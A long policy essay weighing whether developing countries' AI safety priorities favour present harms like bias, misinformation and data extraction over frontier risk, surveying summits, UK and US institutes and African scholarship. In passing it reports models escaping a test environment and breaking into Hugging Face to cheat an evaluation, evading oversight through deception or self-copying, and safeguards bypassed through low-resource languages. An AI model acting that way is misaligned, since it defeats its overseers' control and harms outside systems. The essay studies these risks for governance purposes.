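# Whether developing countries' cooperation on AI safety focuses on bias and misinformation rather than frontier risk

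## What the claim says and where the two agendas came from

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Governments have cooperated on it since 2023 through a series of summits, public bodies that test models and, more recently, the United Nations, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. On a common account, the United States and the United Kingdom worry about what the most capable models may soon make possible, such as new biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Developing countries are said to worry about AI that discriminates, spreads falsehoods and uses data from people who get little in return.

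Chinasa T. Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, argued in *A new writing series* (2025) that the dominant discussion of AI safety often privileges "abstract future scenarios over pressing sociotechnical harms", meaning harms that come from the way a technology and a society interact. This is a criticism of rich countries, and it does not by itself show that developing countries have the reverse priorities. A government can dislike the Western agenda without having the opposite one, or can have several worries at once.

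### Two kinds of risk, and some that fall between

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier risk is danger that grows with a model's capabilities, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, deception of the people testing the model, and loss of human control. Deployment risk is harm that arises when a system meets a particular institution, language or population. Examples include a hiring tool that marks down one ethnic group and a clinic's chatbot that mistranslates a dose. A weak model can do this sort of damage as easily as a strong one, sometimes more easily. Critics also object to data extraction, which means taking data or low-paid data work from a country whose people gain little from the resulting system.

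Misinformation does not fit neatly into either kind of risk. The UK government's plan for its testing institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), put large-scale disinformation campaigns in the same category as weapons acquisition, but put manipulation and damage to trust in institutions in another category, alongside bias. Fraud is similarly hard to classify. On a February 2025 panel transcribed in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expected better models to strengthen the scam centres that operate from Myanmar and Cambodia. Kraprayoon also warned that users may get round a model's safeguards by writing in a low-resource language, one with little digital text for training and testing models. The danger from such misuse grows with the model's capability, but the weakness in its safeguards is a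 deployment problem. Naming misinformation or fraud as the main worry therefore does not show which agenda a minister favours.

Maia Levy Daniel, who spoke about Latin America on the same panel, said that the region has no clear definition of AI safety and that Spanish has no perfect translation of the term. A search of national strategies for "AI safety" would miss governments that worry about the same things under another name.

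### Who counts as a developing country

The most workable meaning of "developing countries" is the members of the Group of 77, because the group has a membership list, unlike the "Global South" or "Global Majority", and negotiates as a bloc at the UN. Seventy-seven states founded it in Geneva in June 1964, and it now has 134 members. The group's membership list used in UN climate talks, in the UNFCCC secretariat's *List of Negotiating Groups*, includes China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Barbados, but not Mexico, Türkiye or South Korea.

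Those four members show how much depends on the boundary.

China builds frontier models. If it counts as a developing country, the division between countries that build these models and countries that live with them no longer matches the division between developed and developing countries. It makes more sense to treat China separately.

Singapore and the UAE provide weaker evidence for the same point. Okolo credits Singapore with 25 AI governance initiatives, and notes that the UAE sponsors its own series of large models, Falcon, and that G42, an AI holding company there, published a Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. Okolo also says that India became the first Global Majority country to launch an AI safety institute in January 2025. Such an institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. India was first only if Singapore is excluded, because Singapore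 designated its own safety institute in May 2024.

Barbados is a contrasting case, relevant because governments met in its capital, Bridgetown, for a summit in November 2026. According to Okolo, in early 2025 no Caribbean country outside Latin America had published a national AI strategy, and little was known about how AI was harming people in the region.

It seems better to keep all the members of the Group of 77 than to drop the richer ones. The World Bank classes Barbados, Singapore, the UAE and Uruguay as high-income countries, and Uruguay chairs the group in New York in 2026, so an income test would exclude its chair. With every member included, it is still important to check whether a finding about "developing countries" rests on two or three wealthy ones.

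### From Bletchley to Paris

The UK put frontier models at the centre of international talks when it convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit's aim, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They defined the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models, plus some narrow systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintended, and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

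Eleven of the 28 were developing countries: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE. China signed as well.

The Bletchley declaration also covered present harms. Before turning to frontier risk, the governments noted AI's uses in housing, employment, health and justice, and recognised that fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection need attention. They also noted the danger of deceptive content and called all of these issues "critically important". They welcomed policies to help developing countries with capacity-building, which means help with the computing power, data, skills and institutions that a country needs to build, test, use or regulate AI. But they put more emphasis on frontier risk, the only one of these concerns for which they set out a programme of work, with a shared scientific assessment and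 risk-based national policies. It is therefore wrong to cite Bletchley as proof either that its signatories ignored present harms or that they gave them the same weight as frontier risk.

The next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, widened the subject to safety, innovation and inclusivity. Singapore was the only developing country whose leader agreed to the declaration of the AI Seoul Summit (2024). A much larger group of ministers agreed to a second text the next day, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which is more specific about frontier risk than anything from Bletchley. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, through deception or by copying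 itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe and to put forward proposals before the next summit.

Ten developing countries signed this statement. Brazil and China, which had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not. The statement mentions privacy, vulnerable groups, and testing methods that consider cultural and linguistic diversity, but it does not contain the words "bias", "misinformation" or "disinformation".

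How large a part developing countries played in this again depends on which countries are considered developing. The counts below come from the lists of signatories, the climate secretariat's list and the World Bank's income classes.

| Who counts | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (27 countries and the EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 with China | 12 | 10 |
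| Group of 77 without China | 11 | 10 |
| The same, without high-income members | 7 | 6 |
| Least developed countries | 1 (Rwanda) | 1 (Rwanda) |

The simplest version of the claim, that developing countries do not take part in cooperation on frontier risk, is false, because ten or eleven of them agreed to it in writing. But more than 120 did not, and the UK and South Korea chose whom to invite. Singapore was the only member of the Alliance of Small Island States at either summit. A country's signature is evidence that its government found the wording acceptable, but it reveals little about which issues the government prioritized.

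For the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the host replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action". The AI Action Summit (2025) drew participants from over 100 countries, and its closing statement put the public interest and narrowing digital divides first, in pursuit of the UN's development goals. According to *AI Action Summit* (2025), a report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, talk of AI risks was sidelined; India, China and more than 50 other countries signed the statement, but the US and the UK did not. India also emphasised AI's uses for development when it hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, as PTI's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes. Both summits moved away from frontier risk and towards access and development, which the popular version of the claim tends to confuse with a move towards bias and misinformation.

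### What the UK and US institutes were for

The other half of the comparison, the "US and UK agenda", has moved just as much.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute a week before Bletchley. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) Sunak promised that it would examine all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Officials gave it three functions in the UK government's founding paper: to test advanced systems, to carry out basic safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies and researchers. It would not regulate, would not certify any system as safe and would not decide on releases. Early tests would probably cover four areas:

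- capabilities that criminals or attackers could misuse, including in cybercrime and in biological and chemical science
- effects on society, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of a system's own safeguards
- loss of control, including the ability to deceive human operators or to replicate without them

Deployment risk was therefore part of the original British plan, at least on paper.

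On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected priorities the staff had always had and that other parts of the department dealt with bias. The second area on the list above seems inconsistent with "always", but that list was a plan for early tests, not a record of how the staff spent their time, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that its focus had been on security from the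 start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The institute's 2025 work also covered more than frontier risk. Kyle listed weapons and cyberattacks, which are frontier risks, along with fraud and child sexual abuse images, which are crimes that people can commit with quite ordinary models.

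The US Department of Commerce announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Its first tasks included developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would make voluntary testing agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include loss of human control. Much of the centre's other work concerns competition: assessing adversaries' AI systems, looking for hidden malicious behaviour in them, securing American dominance of technical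 standards, and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. A developing country could therefore disagree with this agenda without disagreeing about frontier risk.

Since then both governments have turned their attention back to the most capable models. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The British institute now sits in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Ministers have also announced measures against increasingly powerful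 AI (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute's position as delicate because calls for regulation are growing louder.

Okolo's essay came out two days before Britain renamed its AI safety institute and four months before the United States did the same. A comparison between developing countries and "the US and UK agenda" therefore needs to specify which year's agenda it means. A strategy that lists bias, privacy and cybercrime together looks fairly ordinary next to the British plan of 2023, but looks like dissent from the policy of 2025.

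### Three questions and three views

The claim bundles together three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

- **What do developing countries prioritise?** National strategies, statements at the UN and the programmes of regional bodies can answer this, provided that a passing mention does not count the same as a budget or a law.
- **Do those priorities fit the harms they face?** This turns on how much damage bias, misinformation and data extraction do, and on whether frontier hazards reach countries that build no frontier models.
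- **Does the difference obstruct coordination?** Here the evidence lies in what governments signed, refused or stalled, and in why they did so, including in the international network of testing institutes.

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. Developing countries might care most about bias and be right to, and talks on frontier risk might still fail for reasons unrelated to those countries, such as rivalry between the United States and China.

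People who study these countries disagree about what their governments should put first, and the Brookings panel included all the main positions. Some think present harms should come first; Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke about Oceania, said that AI safety is about "controlling present damage". Others think developing countries should give frontier risk more weight because its effects will reach them too, as Kraprayoon argued of cybercrime in Southeast Asia. A third group puts development and access first, because a country without its own computing power, data or skills has little control over either kind of risk. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies raised this concern for the Caribbean.

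## The view that present harms should come first

In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He argued that safety spreads with the technology when countries agree on how to test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) replied that his argument assumes countries already agree on what safety is. Orembo works for Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

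The reply is probably the most careful recent case for putting present harms first, and it builds on work from 2025. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) warned that while powerful states concentrate on the technical side of AI safety, AI's socio-economic effects "may be overlooked in global governance efforts". Okolo had already gone further in February 2025 by calling the existential risks at the centre of the discussion "speculative".

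### How a model can pass every test and still do harm

Orembo separates deployment risks from what the article calls model risks, which lie in what a system can do and are close to frontier risk. Orembo's examples of deployment risk are a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers, a digital identity programme that citizens cannot refuse, an automated welfare system with no route of appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

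1. Safety institutes mostly test what a model can do.
2. Whether the model harms anyone also depends on who uses it, in what language, and what happens when it goes wrong.
3. Those conditions change when a model crosses a border, even if the model does not.
4. A model can therefore pass every frontier test and still be unsafe somewhere else.
5. Countries that cannot test imported systems have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, so these harms stay under-measured, and coordination around the existing tests spreads the blind spot.

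Few people would dispute the point about borders. A test of whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent does not show whether it can translate a prescription. Orembo cites the UN's scientific panel on AI on cases where machines translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied eight deployments in seven countries and 18 languages, partly through 17 interviews with developers and specialists. They found that language and institution were among six factors that shaped how teams built and used the systems. The study supports the premise that a deployed system is more than its model, but it does not show how much harm results.

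*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Some of these clinics may lack the second doctor who might catch a model's bad advice in a well-staffed hospital.

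It is less clear that the gap matters more than what the tests already cover. Orembo calls deployment risks "existential" because of their slow violence, but the word seems too strong. Exclusion from credit can ruin a household, yet calling both that and the end of a society "existential" makes the two harder to compare.

### The "safe background"

Orembo argues that AI safety proposals assume a society with working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and connectivity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. A transparency report or voluntary commitment can be reasonable in such a society because its institutions "convert disclosure into consequences". A newspaper reports the failure, and then somebody sues or a regulator opens an inquiry. Where those institutions are missing, the same measures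 stop working or do new damage.

California's law on frontier models depends on disclosure. According to Ireri and colleagues, it requires developers to publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Someone in Lusaka can read the framework but has no obvious way to hold the developer to it.

Kraprayoon, who puts more weight on frontier risk than Orembo does, made the related point on the Brookings panel that a country copying whole sections of the EU's AI Act may not have the capacity to apply them. Segun and colleagues count data protection laws in 36 of Africa's 54 countries, but say enforcement remains a problem, which leaves room for abuses such as predatory lending.

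All this makes the assumption plausible, but Orembo does not compare the results of the same rule in two countries. Institutions fail people in rich countries too. Okolo lists Black, Latinx, Indigenous and disabled people among those AI systems disproportionately harm there. Orembo accepts that the difference is one of degree.

The argument is also a problem for Orembo's own remedy, which is to build African institutions that can test imported systems. Test results are a kind of disclosure, so the same weak courts would limit their effect. They would still be useful to buyers, because a health ministry can decline a model that failed tests in Kinyarwanda without going to court. Rwanda's national AI policy already suggests guidelines for government purchasing, according to Segun and colleagues.

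### Who decides what counts as a safety problem

Whoever runs the tests also chooses what to test for, and people can easily conclude that a harm nobody measures is rare. According to Orembo, Costa Rica's science minister observed in Geneva that when AI infrastructure is concentrated, so is the evidence about its risks. Safety institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with the companies, and few developing countries belong to the institutes' network.

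Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that lists of AI risks reflect people's choices about what to name and measure, even though they look objective. If everyone treats risk as something inside the model, responsibility for it falls to the laboratories and the experts who evaluate their systems. One of their examples is a frontier incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Press reports described a rogue agent, but an independent investigation also detailed several human design and configuration decisions that contributed. So Orembo's claim that risk depends on relationships around the model seems to apply to frontier risk too.

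Frontier developers publish safety frameworks in which they choose what will trigger added safeguards for a model. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reports that most of these frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

Silva also used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten research conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the method. Each paper could belong to only one class, and the definitions put discrimination and privacy loss under ethics, and misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk under safety. A paper mainly about racial bias in a chatbot would normally have counted as ethics, even if its authors considered it safety research.

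The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, is a clearer example of how the scope can change. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues sorted Africa's risks using the categories of the report's first edition, which they described as the gold standard in the field. That edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Six months later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped all four topics.

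They did this after a consultation, to complement the UN's scientific panel, which considers the broader concerns. The new edition still covers scams, manipulation, unreliable systems and lost jobs. Its advisory panel included nominees from developing countries such as Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, though it gave only technical feedback. "Exclusion" would therefore be too strong a word, but the episode does support the complaint that African researchers work with categories that other people can change.

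Okolo's evidence on testing is weaker. Okolo objects that common benchmarks such as MMLU and TruthfulQA rely on Western or American knowledge, and suggests adding West African and Brazilian school examinations and Thailand's medical licensing test. Most of these tests measure what a model knows, so the objection may show that developers have a narrow idea of ability rather than a narrow idea of danger.

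Local testing would not remove the dependence on foreign companies either. In Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which supports African researchers in AI safety, pointed out that African developers who rely on openly released models remain "at the will of model producers" and of the countries where those companies are based.

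### Misdirected, or only incomplete?

Some holders of this view think the frontier agenda is a mistake. Kereopa-Yorke told the Brookings panel that the AI safety movement had failed because it had become "a form of technological theology" that chased undefined futures, but acknowledged that its goals were important. Okolo's use of the word "speculative" suggests a similar criticism. That word was easier to defend in February 2025 than it is now because, although extinction is still a forecast, the break-in at Hugging Face has since happened.

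Orembo calls worries about frontier models "legitimate concerns" that deserve serious attention, and says that global coordination on safety is necessary. But Orembo rejects the idea that passing the frontier tests shows a model is safe, and the idea that countries can usefully harmonise their tests before they have discussed what the tests are for.

Segun and colleagues likewise discuss cybercrime and autonomous weapons as well as bias, and they want an African safety institute to have enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. However, they say little about the more extreme risks. One heading in the paper includes "loss of control", but the section covers drones, arms trafficking and armed groups that might hijack military systems, and does not discuss models that evade human oversight.

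Other groups that complain of exclusion also mix the two kinds of risk. *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), from Orembo's organisation, Research ICT Africa, describes a researcher who prompted an AI agent to design toxic substances without safety guardrails. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and other young campaigners from several developing countries, lists language bias and human rights alongside safety institutes and a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons.

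The best evidence that the frontier agenda is incomplete rather than wrong comes from Ireri and colleagues, including Okolo. They accept that frontier models pose a severe risk, but ask whether the usual tests would detect it in Africa. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic damage in hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but roughly 150% of Kenya's, so an AI disaster could wreck an African economy without meeting the developers' definition. Ireri and colleagues instead propose a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP, or about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe.

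They conclude that Africa is more likely to expose misalignment failures common to all models, where a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, than to produce failures unique to the region. If so, misalignment research done in London or San Francisco should also benefit people in Nairobi.

Even so, taking frontier tests to Africa would not fully answer Orembo. Under the definition Ireri and colleagues use, a harm is severe only if it comes on quickly enough to overwhelm ordinary ways of coping and would not have happened without the AI system. The harm from a lender's software that turns away informal workers year after year would probably not qualify. Better frontier tests would miss such slow harms by design, which is a reason to do other work in addition to testing for weapons.

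A gap in coverage also does not show that present harms should come first. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, a practitioner working on AI safety in Africa also objects to exclusion but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The writer uses a role at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to press for more attention to catastrophic risk.

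A better argument for prioritizing present harms is that a developing country's first efforts may well achieve more there than on frontier risk. Institutes in rich countries already test models for weapons and hacking risks, while far fewer people test them in Hausa or for use in a rural clinic. This argument could hold even if frontier risk is the larger danger, but it depends on rich countries doing the frontier work properly and sharing what they find.

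### Whether this is a job for ordinary regulation

A sceptic might accept that all of these harms are real but say that they are not AI safety issues. Discrimination in lending is a matter for financial regulators and equality law, and an unfair welfare decision is a matter for the courts. The UK government took a similar view when it told its renamed institute not to focus on bias and left the subject to other officials. This view has some merit, because experts on pathogens or hacking are not usually experts on welfare law. A definition of safety that includes electronic waste, as that of Segun and colleagues does, also gives a small agency little help in deciding what to work on.

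The usual reply is that leaving these harms to other regulators works only if those regulators exist and have power. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) recounts a warning by Samuel Segun, lead author of the African agenda, that laws without enforcement can give an illusion of protection.

Jurisdiction is also a problem. A Kenyan regulator may be able to punish a Kenyan clinic, but the defect may lie in a model made abroad. Podar and colleagues compare this with the 1980s and 1990s, when rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weaker environmental laws, a trade that led to an international treaty, the Basel Convention. They fear that AI companies could exploit weak regulation in the same way.

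This reply works for some of Orembo's examples but not others. The translation failure is a fault in the model that testers can find before release. The same is true of the failures in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026), which describes how safety filters designed in English can break down when people use low-resource languages or mix Hindi with English. Safety institutes have reason to test for this however their job is defined, since a filter that misses a slur in one of these languages may also miss a request for help with a weapon.

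If a welfare office hears no appeals, or citizens cannot refuse a digital identity, the fault is in how the government uses the system. Testing the model will not reveal such faults, and the country's own courts or parliament would have to correct them. Credit scoring needs both testing and regulation, because a tester can find out whom the software rejects, but only a regulator can make the lender change it.

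## The view that developing countries should give frontier risk more weight

People who hold this view worry that governments in developing countries think about AI in general but rarely about what much more capable systems could do. They do not deny that bias and misinformation do harm. Three of them, Cecil Abungu, Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek, helped write the African agenda of Segun and colleagues.

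Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They defined "highly capable AI" as systems that match or beat people at economically valuable tasks, and expected it within five to ten years. They described six ways such systems could hurt developing countries: by undercutting cheap labour, making wars deadlier, entrenching repressive governments, manipulating people, subordinating local cultures to Western ones, and causing mass death if they pursue goals their makers did not intend.

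That list is broader than frontier risk. A model that answers a Kenyan's questions with American assumptions is mostly a deployment problem, and such models already exist. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) make a clearer distinction in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. They use "proximate safety" for near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, and "structural safety" for longer-term risks, such as a few states or companies gaining too much power, or advanced systems acting against human welfare. They do not rank one above the other. But they found that African governments largely leave structural risks out of their speeches and strategies, and they think this is a mistake because no country can manage those risks through its own laws alone.

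### Borders and weak institutions

A dangerous model can hurt people in a country even if it runs elsewhere, and Abungu and colleagues doubt that a government could keep one out. People can get around a block on an online model by using a virtual private network, which hides where they are connecting from. Even China's firewall does not stop everyone. A government could try to restrict the computers that run the model, but it would struggle to identify the right data centres, which may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues conclude that developing countries need to influence such systems now, while companies are still building them.

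Danger can also spread from developing countries to the rest of the world. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay from shortly before the Bletchley summit, gives the example of software for designing biological agents, which needs comparatively little computing power. If one country fails to stop someone from publishing a tool that helps make weapons, every other country is exposed.

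Developing countries have a stake in frontier safety, but it doesn't follow that they should spend much on it. If British testers prevent a catastrophe, Malawi benefits whether or not it contributed, and an extra month of work by a Malawian official would barely change the odds. Each small country can reason this way, so the argument for giving frontier risk more weight is stronger for a large country such as India, or for a group of countries acting together.

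Poor countries with weak institutions have their own reason to worry about frontier AI. Abungu and colleagues point out that Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017 alone. Armed groups could get AI weapons from foreign governments instead of building them. Iran, Russia and the UAE have been accused of supplying drones and other weapons in Sudan. AI could also make repression easier, especially where courts are corrupt and civil society groups are short of money. An autocrat who relied on AI would depend less on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders.

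Orembo starts from the same missing safeguards and concludes that present harms deserve more attention. Both conclusions seem reasonable, since honest courts and a competent data protection authority would help against both a biased welfare system today and a much more powerful surveillance system later. The argument therefore supports building institutions more than it supports frontier testing. It is also somewhat awkward to ask governments to guard against their own future repression, although Abungu and colleagues also ask researchers and civil society to pressure them.

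### Rules that set early

Iluobe and Selvan argue that decisions about infrastructure, standards and governance are difficult to reverse, so governments that put off thinking about long-term risks will have fewer options later. Adan similarly warns rich countries that early agreements may include terms that other countries later refuse to accept. Adan cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, both led by rich countries, which seemingly faltered because the countries left out distrusted them. These examples are not ideal, because France's withdrawal did much to defeat the investment agreement and the European Parliament voted down the one on counterfeiting. If exclusive agreements tend to fail, countries outside them also have less reason to fear being locked into their terms.

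Patents on medicines are a better test. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) recounts how a 1994 world trade agreement required all member countries to grant patents lasting at least 20 years, including on drugs. As HIV spread, South Africa and others argued that public health should come before patents. In June 2001 the African countries at the World Trade Organization, with 17 others including Brazil and India, asked for a special session on access to medicines. That November the organisation's members declared that governments could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent, and could each decide when this was justified. In August 2003 they let countries without drug factories import cheaper copies made under such licences.

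Developing countries changed a rule that seemed fixed, but only in 2003, in the middle of an epidemic. AI policy has been less rigid so far. Britain and the United States rewrote the missions of their testing institutes within two years, and the summits have changed emphasis from one host to the next. Technical standards and long contracts for computing power probably carry a greater risk of lock-in than summit declarations do.

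### What absence costs

Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan fear "governance dependency", in which rules made elsewhere shape African AI systems without reflecting African priorities.

One example comes from the Brookings article on open models in Africa. In January 2025 the US government decided to require licences for exporting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced systems, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. Eighteen allies were exempt, none of them African. African governments might have struggled to get licences because they were not equipped to enforce safeguards against, for example, chemical and biological threats. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

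The example shows that a country with weak safeguards can lose access to technology. Absence from international talks was less clearly the problem, because the US government made the rule alone and a seat at a UN meeting would hardly have changed it. Tombe and Kilungu likewise argue in *Priorities for Africa* that global governance is insufficient without stronger national and regional responses.

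Developing countries' absence from the talks can also harm other countries. If companies exploit weak regulation, as Podar and colleagues fear, rich countries have a good reason to invite developing ones. But a poor country that wants investment may see its weak rules as an advantage.

### Whether safety supports development

*AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) calls a government's choice between safety and growth a "false dichotomy". Wiaterek and Perlo argue that people adopt AI only if they trust it, and that trust depends on safeguards that suit local conditions. A country with trained staff, safety laws and competent agencies is also better prepared to develop its own AI industry. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) applies the argument to nuclear power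 and mobile banking.

The Bataan nuclear power station, built near a volcano in the Philippines, cost more than $2 billion but never went into operation. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster and the fall of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, the new government decided not to start it up. Wiaterek and colleagues use the plant to illustrate what can happen when planners ignore local risks, such as a shortage of engineers or a hazardous environment. They contrast it with the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which includes safety standards in the training and infrastructure programmes it uses to help countries acquire nuclear technology. A country that follows this approach pays for safety early, when it can still change the site or the design fairly cheaply.

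The comparison is suggestive, but Bataan had other problems, including allegations of corruption. A sceptic could also say that safety worries kept the plant from generating electricity. The case gives a government reason to deal with safety early, but it does not show that safety pays for itself.

The banking case is M-PESA, a Kenyan service that lets people keep and send money by phone. Wiaterek and colleagues say its institutional backing and strong security reassured users, whose widespread adoption of the service transformed the economy. This is plausible, because few people would keep their savings in an account that might vanish. But those users were reassured by the security of M-PESA itself. The equivalent in AI would be a reliable loan app or clinic chatbot, which a government could promote without doing anything about biological weapons.

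Lack of trust may not be the main obstacle to adoption. Wiaterek and colleagues say that public trust in AI is already high in developing countries, and Abungu and colleagues consider that trust dangerous because it makes people easier to manipulate. Businesses may be warier. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers worldwide agree on, polling and research show that safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to adoption, especially of AI agents. That finding is not specific to developing countries.

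Wiaterek and colleagues also cite the cost of cybercrime, though one of their figures must be wrong. They put the cost to African countries in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but 10% of Kenya's annual output alone is about $13 billion.

Wiaterek and Perlo recommend something more modest than a switch to frontier risk, and Orembo could accept most of it. They want researchers in developing countries to work on local problems, such as testing models in local languages and measuring AI's effects on informal work, instead of copying research under way elsewhere. They also want regional bodies such as the African AI Council to pool scientific talent and speak for their members on catastrophic risks.

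### Is safety a luxury?

Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge the main objection to their view, which is that a government short of clinics, schools and power stations may be right to devote its limited capacity to those and treat AI safety as a luxury until it is richer. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman, went further in 2025 and said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" when people there lack electricity.

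They offer two replies. One is that the most important risks are already here: disinformation, misuse of surveillance, job losses and a growing dependence on foreign technology. The other is that politics helps create the apparent conflict between safety and opportunity, partly because large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities. Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off "largely artificial".

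Neither reply settles the matter. Disinformation and surveillance are present harms, so some safety work is urgent, but frontier risk might still be able to wait. A trade-off can also be real even if companies exaggerate it. An official who spends a month learning about model evaluations can't spend that month on a health records system, and in many ministries skilled people are probably scarcer than money.

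A more persuasive argument seems to be that the first steps are cheap. Abungu and colleagues ask governments to appoint expert study groups on highly capable AI, cover its risks in national and regional policies, and form coalitions that can press companies and Western governments. For countries that want to run tests, Ireri and colleagues suggest open tools, tiered tests, and sharing methods and results. The luxury objection applies to a poor country building its own version of the British institute, but not to paying a few people to read what that institute publishes and advise ministers on it.

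Even the South Centre, a development think tank that developing countries' governments set up, calls in its paper *AI and the Global South* (2026) for a proactive approach to regulation that combines safeguards with innovation.

### Influence without laboratories

One objection is that a study group is a waste of effort, however little it costs, if its government cannot affect what companies in California do. Adan disagrees with this objection but explains the reasoning behind it, which is that most of the danger comes from a few countries with leading AI companies, and a small group can agree more quickly than a large one. Other countries often follow later, as many did with the EU's data protection law and with the global minimum tax, which began in OECD and G20 talks and grew to include more than 130 countries.

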